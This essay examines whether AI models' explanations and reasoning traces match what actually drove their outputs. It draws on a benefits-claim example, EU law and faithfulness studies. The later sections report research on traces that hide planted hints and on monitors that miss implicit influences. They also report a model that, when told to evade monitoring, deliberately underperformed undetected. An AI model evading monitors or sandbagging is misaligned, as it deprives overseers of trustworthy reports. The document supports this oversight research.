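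This is a good objection to the view that an office owes people only explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a related suggestion, that decision-makers should evaluate a model's reasons as arguments rather than as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. A caseworker can check the argument "her form doesn't mention the deposit" against the file without knowing anything about the model.

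But a justification fails a claimant in at least three situations. If the real cause is unlawful, as the postcode might be, she needs to know it to challenge it. If she wants to know what to change before she applies again, a justification may send her in the wrong direction. And if the office can generate a new justification whenever she disproves the old one, the dispute may never end. A language model makes this last problem worse because it can search a 40-page file for further grounds in seconds. An office could prevent this by committing to the grounds in its first letter and paying the claim if they fail.

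So people may be owed both a justification and an explanation. A justification lets the cleaner argue about whether the refusal was right, and an explanation lets her find out whether the office made the decision properly.

### What the writer of an explanation can know

The second premise is true of many office systems. If one model calculates the score and a separate language model writes the letter, the language model may have only the file and the number 0.85. It can suggest what would usually make such a claim suspicious, as a new caseworker could, but it has no information about how the first model calculated the score. The same applies when a caseworker asks a chat assistant about yesterday's advice in a new conversation.

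The premise is less certain when a language model explains an answer it has just given. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model produces the explanation through the same process as the answer, without any record of how it reached that answer. But a model generates its later words partly from the internal calculations that produced its earlier ones, so some information about the causes could carry over. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

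That makes authorship weak evidence for an account, but the argument still holds because its second premise is only that the process *need not* have access. A process with some access can still make serious mistakes. Barot describes a test in which a model often chose the right diagnosis but misread the medical image, so its reasoning was flawed even though its answer was correct. A doctor who checked the reasoning might have rejected a correct diagnosis.

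The text of a summary can come directly from the calculation. For example, a simple program might add three points for an undeclared deposit and two for irregular wages, refuse claims with five or more, and print those points in the letter. Jacovi and Goldberg warn, however, that the assertion that a model is inherently easy to interpret still needs testing.

### People misreport their reasons too

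Defenders of models' accounts can reply that people often don't know why they acted either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as the reason, and almost all denied that it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what usually causes such behaviour, which an outside observer could also have supplied.

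The finding makes a caseworker's stated reasons weaker evidence, but it doesn't make a model's reasons any stronger. It may seem unfair to demand more of a model if offices accept a caseworker's reasons anyway, but the finding gives them a reason to check both.

A caseworker's reasons differ from a model's in two further ways. A colleague can hold a caseworker to her reason by asking why she paid a similar claim last week, and she may decide the next one differently as a result. A reason that a model writes in one conversation doesn't affect the next file unless the office builds a system to enforce it. The office can also test a model's reason in a way that it can't test a person's, by running the same application again with only the postcode changed. A caseworker who had already read the file would remember it. A higher standard for models is therefore fair, at least where such a test is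 easy to run.

### Whose reasons does the office owe?

When a caseworker decides with a model's help, the office could explain the decision by giving the caseworker's reasons, the reasons for the model's output, or both. The right choice depends on whether the caseworker's judgment, the model's output, or both determined the decision.

If the caseworker read the cleaner's file and used the score as one piece of evidence, the office mainly owes the cleaner the caseworker's reasons, including that she used a score and how much weight she gave it. If the caseworker always follows the score, her reason is that the score was above 0.8. That reason is faithful but explains little, because it leaves out what produced the score and why the office refuses claims above 0.8. The office then owes the cleaner an explanation of the model's output and the manager's reasons for the threshold.

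Summaries make decisions harder to explain. Suppose the caseworker reads only the eight-line summary, which omits the sister's letter explaining the deposit, and refuses the claim because "the claimant has not explained the deposit". This reason may be completely faithful to her thinking, but it is false about the file. It also leaves out what made the difference, which is that she would have paid the claim if the summary had included the letter. An adequate explanation has to cover the whole decision process, including her use of a summary and what that summary omitted.

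The office might also have a language model draft the refusal letter after the caseworker has decided. If the letter gives reasons other than hers, they played no part in the decision, because the drafting model didn't help make it. She can avoid this by writing down her main reasons first and using the model only to improve the wording.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

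A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had found her not creditworthy. When she tried to find out why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false.

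The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of some other procedure wouldn't be enough. If the real assessment differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real one.

The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. The Court said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed with different data, which is what the loan applicant's adviser tested. A letter that met this standard might tell the applicant that an income of €40,000 would have made no difference, but that a different postcode would have led to approval.

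It is less clear how someone in her position could check that the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice didn't require these specific disclosures. If a company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did. In disputed cases, the regulator or court may be the only one able to compare the explanation with the calculation.

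The ruling covers decisions that count as solely automated. After the SCHUFA case, that includes a score that a lender draws on strongly. It probably doesn't include a refusal by a caseworker who considered the file properly, even if the model's recommendation influenced her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act would fill much of that gap because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, whether or not a person was involved. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation owes them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended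 Act, the high-risk list includes systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits, assess creditworthiness or help authorities examine asylum applications. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence for solely automated decisions.

Article 86's wording suits the question of whose reasons the office must give, because it covers both the model's role and the decision itself. It less clearly requires those reasons to be faithful. A bank could argue that income was a "main element" of its refusal because its policy mentions income, even though the applicant's postcode caused the refusal. A court could reject that argument by reading Article 86 in line with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but the article doesn't contain the words "actually applied".

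The Act exempts some systems that only carry out a preparatory task for an assessment, and a vendor could argue that a summarising tool does only that. If that argument succeeded, the cleaner would have no right under Article 86 to learn about the summary that led to her losing the claim.

It is also unclear whether the right is in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the parts of the Act not already in force and not postponed by the Omnibus began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, and it isn't among the eleven changes to the Act listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide. On that reading, claimants already have the right. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk because it is on the list don't apply until 2 December 2027. An office could therefore argue that no such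 system legally exists yet.

The amended text doesn't settle the point. The Act's fines of up to €15 million don't cover breaches of Article 86, although member states can add their own penalties. Until a court or the European Commission resolves the mismatch, someone refused by a caseworker who used a model's advice can ask for an explanation under Article 86 but may not get one.

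## Tests of whether models' accounts match what produced their outputs

Finding out whether an explanation is faithful takes an experiment, and researchers mostly use one of these three.

| Test | What the benefits office would do | What counts in the account's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | Add a hint to a claim, such as "a senior colleague would refuse this", and see whether the recommendation changes from "pay" to "refuse" | It mentions the hint |
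| Prediction | Ask people to forecast the recommendation on a similar claim, some with the account and some without | People who have read it forecast better |
| Intervention | Remove the stated reason from the claim and run it again | The recommendation changes |

### Planting a cue

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added hints to test questions, such as the supposed opinion of an expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the steps the models wrote before answering didn't mention the hints. At the time, models wrote such steps mainly when prompted to. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write many such steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer.

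In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged six kinds of hint in their reasoning traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete.

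Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. Across 10,276 switches, 70% of the traces did, ranging from 40% to 90% across models. The rate was 79% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key and 36% for a false reminder that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

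These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For hints from a "Stanford professor", the rate was 54% when Claude Sonnet 4 classified the traces, but 97% under a method that accepted any trace with phrases such as "the professor believes". A trace can mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of a separate argument. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer test used more explicit hints and a looser standard, and that the model may have changed.

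An explicit hint is also easier to spot than most of what could bias a benefits decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) had a monitor read a model's traces to detect what had shifted the model's behaviour. The monitor detected 60–94% of shifts when the prompt openly pushed the model towards something it was supposed to hide. When the influence was only a feature of the case, such as an irrelevant detail about a job candidate, detection fell by 41–46 percentage points in two of the four settings. Instructions that a developer might add to reduce bias lowered detection further, to as little as 5%, but the detail still affected the output. If an office tells its model to ignore nationality, the model could therefore still use nationality without mentioning it in its accounts.

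Suppose nationality was decisive in 100 of 1,000 refusals. If the accounts mention it in 60 of those cases and no others, it was decisive in 40 of the 940 refusals whose accounts don't mention it, or about 4%. If they mention it in only five, it was decisive in 95 of the remaining 995, or about 9.5%. That is almost the same as the 10% rate among all refusals, so an account that doesn't mention nationality is hardly evidence that nationality wasn't decisive.

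Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They had models write many traces for the same question. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one small Google model. But a model can reach 89% in 16 attempts even if each trace has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly increased mentions of hints hidden in formatting.

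Better evidence comes from replacing the whole trace with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases that the planted-cue test had marked as unfaithful. The trace was contributing to those answers even though it didn't mention the cue. This is a fair defence of traces as a research tool, but it doesn't help a loan applicant whose letter mentions her income and omits that her postcode also affected the decision.

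### Forecasting the model's answers

Newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves testers with fewer cases to examine. Mayne and colleagues designed their prediction test, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, partly to avoid this problem. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a similar question, and forecasts the answer to the second question with and without the model's account of the first. If a is the share of correct forecasts without the account and b the share with it, the gain is

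(b − a) / (1 − a).

If observers are right 70% of the time without the account and 80% with it, the account removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions on topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and five other models acted as observers for 7,000 pairs of questions. The models' accounts raised the observers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which corresponds to the 11–37% gains mentioned earlier.

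The accounts also had substantial failings. The smallest model's accounts misled all five observers about twice as often as the leading models' accounts did. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall arises because models don't always answer the same question the same way, so nobody could forecast their answers perfectly. But for one Qwen model, an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have gained 78%, whereas observers given the accounts gained 36%.

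Models' own accounts were only slightly more useful than outside models' accounts of the same answers. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 36% with the model's own accounts and 32% with those of outside models. Across the five families, outside models' accounts produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain without any self-knowledge. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a sensible guess about why anyone would give that answer. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no obvious reason to misreport, and they warn that an average gain may not be enough assurance where a single failure could be serious.

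### Changing the stated reason

An intervention test changes the part of the input that a model's account identifies as important, then checks whether the output changes. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked models to classify short texts and name the word that mattered most. If a model classified "I hate waking up early" as negative and named "hate", they blanked out that word and asked again. The account passed if the classification changed. On a set of short posts, accounts from one model with 13 billion parameters passed only 14% of the time.

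Doi and colleagues then blanked out each word in turn, found the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, and trained the model to name that word. The pass rate rose to 26%. This is better than it looks, because removing even the words used for training changed the classification in only about 30% of cases. The training also made the model better at rewriting a text to change its own classification, which suggests that it had learned more than to list certain words.

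The gains weren't universal, and on news articles a smaller model's pass rate fell from 25% to 20%. The models were also old and small, and naming a word is much easier than explaining a decision on a 40-page file. Zaman and Srivastava warn that in similar training, rewarding a model for mentioning hints may produce more mentions without making its accounts match the causes of its outputs more closely.

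Testers can also edit a model's reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the trace that said to leave him out, for a reason that was either absurd (a hatred of humans) or reasonable (pseudo-scientists had misused his name). The share of lists with the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, so the traces affected the answers. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing.

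| Model | Gave the absurd reason when asked | Gave the reasonable reason when asked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 14% |

In most other cases, the models gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question even when the list still included the item. An inserted sentence is also an unusual cause of a model's output, but a caseworker who asks an assistant why it made a recommendation relies on this same kind of answer.

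Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on altered inputs don't suit language models. Even without random variation, removing a comma can change an answer, so a changed recommendation may have nothing to do with the reason the tester removed. A model may also keep its answer after the tester removes the evidence, because it fills the gap with what it learned in training. Altered texts may also sound unnatural and trigger unusual behaviour.

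An office can deal with much of this by running each version several times and making harmless edits as a control. If correcting a typing error reverses the recommendation as often as removing the deposit does, the test hasn't shown that the deposit matters. The office can also avoid artificial texts by comparing pairs of real cases, as Mayne and colleagues did. If a model still recommends refusal after the office removes every trace of the deposit, "because of the deposit" is an unreliable explanation, even if nobody knows what the model used instead.

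### Models that judge summaries

An office might use one model to check or choose between case summaries written by another. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether the reasons a model gives for such judgments come from the summaries themselves. They showed five small models pairs of summaries with the same content in different words, and varied only the labels attributing each summary to a kind of software.

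The models' written reasons changed greatly with the labels, even when the verdict stayed the same. When the researchers revealed the correct labels after a verdict made under swapped ones, the models reversed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. Padding one summary with redundant text moved verdicts towards that summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30–55% of the models' explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail.

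Asking the models to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict made the padding problem worse. A stricter procedure required the model to write notes with quotations from the texts, then score and rank the summaries using only those notes. Reversals fell to 5–22%, and padding moved verdicts by at most 2 points. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of their results are hard to interpret because swapping the labels alone hardly changed the ordinary judge's verdicts. But the procedure is easy to copy. A benefits office could make its model quote the relevant pages before it recommends anything, and reject any later reason that isn't among the quotations.

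### Summaries of reasoning traces

A trace can run to thousands of words, so a short summary is much easier to read. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) records that in March 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral displayed the raw trace in their chat products, but Anthropic displayed a summary. It says that providers control such summaries and intend them partly to limit the leakage of sensitive material. A provider may therefore leave something out for reasons unrelated to the reader's needs.

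A model's reasoning trace may omit the factor that decided its output, and a summary of the trace may drop that factor even when the trace includes it. If traces mention the decisive factor 70% of the time and summaries keep 80% of those mentions, someone who reads only the summary learns of it 56% of the time. A summariser can only guess at what the trace left out, and the guess would look the same as a report. The summariser's instructions also affect what is lost. One template in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls for "key events and outcomes" in fewer than 250 words, but not for doubts or rejected options, which might be what a claimant most needs to know.

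The final answer can also leave out much of what the trace contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a planted hint had changed the answer. In 55% of them, the trace contained words about the hint but the answer didn't. In 12%, neither did. A keyword search can't show whether the trace admitted relying on the hint, but an office that has the trace should still keep it along with the answer.

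*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained to write shorter reasoning traces. Most of the traces became less useful for predicting the model's answers, but some training methods cut their length by 40–65% without this loss. The traces still acknowledged biasing hints about as often as before. The models' reasoning was itself shorter, so the result may not hold for a summary of a long trace.

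The study's second measure is monitorability, or how well a person or program can detect particular behaviour by reading the trace. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Sify attributes the decrease to Astra's greater control over its own trace. In some tests where researchers had instructed it to evade monitoring, the model deliberately did badly without being detected. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations later that month, so the launch figures may be out of date.

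Given the report, an office can't assume that a more capable model comes with a more informative trace. If it tested traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and then switched to Astra, it would have to repeat the tests. An office that sees only summaries also has less to check than OpenAI, which has full traces and its own monitoring software. The report doesn't show, however, that Astra's trace about a benefits claim would be less faithful than an older model's. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that neither faithfulness nor monitorability establishes the other. A monitor might recognise misconduct from a trace that misstates what caused it, and a faithful trace might be too obscure for a monitor to use.

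### Feature weights put into words

For a scoring model, an office can start from feature weights. One simple way to calculate them, which Doi and colleagues used for words, is

weight of an input = score with the input − score without it.

If removing the deposit lowers the cleaner's score from 0.85 to 0.40, the deposit has a weight of 0.45. But suppose her bank statement also shows a high balance, and the model gives her 0.85 if either the deposit or the high balance is present. Removing only one leaves the score at 0.85, so each gets a weight of zero, although removing both would lower the score to 0.40. The statement "Neither the deposit nor your balance affected your score" would be false even though it matches the weights.

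Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, represent a score as a sum of contributions. They may divide the 0.45 between the deposit and the balance, but a sum can't show that either alone would have been enough. When a language model turns these contributions into sentences, the fault remains, and the model can add the errors of wording described earlier. Descriptions of a model's internal parts also have problems. Feldhus and Kopf report that they vary with the prompt and with the model that writes them, and are often too general.

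Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using a fixed output format and checking the sentences against the numbers. An office can also measure the two kinds of error separately with a prediction test. Suppose people correctly forecast whether a score will be above or below the threshold 70% of the time without help, 79% when they see the weights, and 75% when they see only the sentences. The weights add 9 percentage points, and putting them into words loses 4 of those. People could also forecast better with the sentences than with the weights, if they misread the numbers and the sentences help them.

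### A prediction test for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its recommending model's accounts are good enough to use. It picks 400 pairs of past claims, with the two claims in each pair differing in only one detail, and gives each pair to two caseworkers. Both see the first claim and the model's recommendation, but only one sees the model's account of that recommendation. Each caseworker then predicts what the model will recommend for the second claim. The office uses two people because someone who did the same pair twice would remember it the second time.

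The two recommendations differ in 30% of the pairs, so a caseworker who always forecasts "no change" would be right 70% of the time. Caseworkers without the account also get 70% right (280 forecasts), while those with it get 82% right (328 forecasts). The improvement is 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 18), or 40% of the 30 points possible. The office then separates the results by the detail that differed.

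| Detail that differs | Pairs | Right without the account | Right with the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the deposit | 160 | 112 (70%) | 144 (90%) |
| Hours or wages | 160 | 112 (70%) | 136 (85%) |
| A letter of explanation | 80 | 56 (70%) | 48 (60%) |

The accounts help with deposits and wages but seem to mislead people about letters. Perhaps caseworkers often read in them that the claimant "has not explained" something and so expect a letter to change the recommendation, but the model doesn't read attachments. With only 80 pairs, the 10-point fall could be chance, since the interval runs from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of 5. But the interval excludes an improvement like the ones for deposits and wages, and the average of 82% would have hidden this difference.

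*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* proposes that any claim about such texts come with a "licensing statement" naming the property tested, the text the testers could see and the evidence connecting the two. The benefits office would need different results for different uses.

| Use of the account | Result the office needs first |
|---|---|
| Estimating how the model will treat similar claims | Better forecasts for the kind of detail in question, such as deposits |
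| Telling a claimant what would have changed the recommendation | An intervention on her own claim, in which that change reverses the recommendation in repeated runs |
| Detecting deliberate evasion from traces | A high detection rate on the current version, in tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring |
| Ruling out the influence of nationality or postcode | No result about accounts is enough. The office has to compare altered copies of real files |
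| Giving caseworkers points to check in a file | No result about faithfulness, as long as the file supports each point |

In this example, the office could use the accounts to train staff in how the model treats deposits, but not to tell the cleaner that a letter would have helped her. To find out whether it would have, the office would have to type the sister's explanation into the form, where the model can read it, and run the claim again. If the recommendation changed to "pay", the office would have an explanation it could defend and a good reason to pay her.
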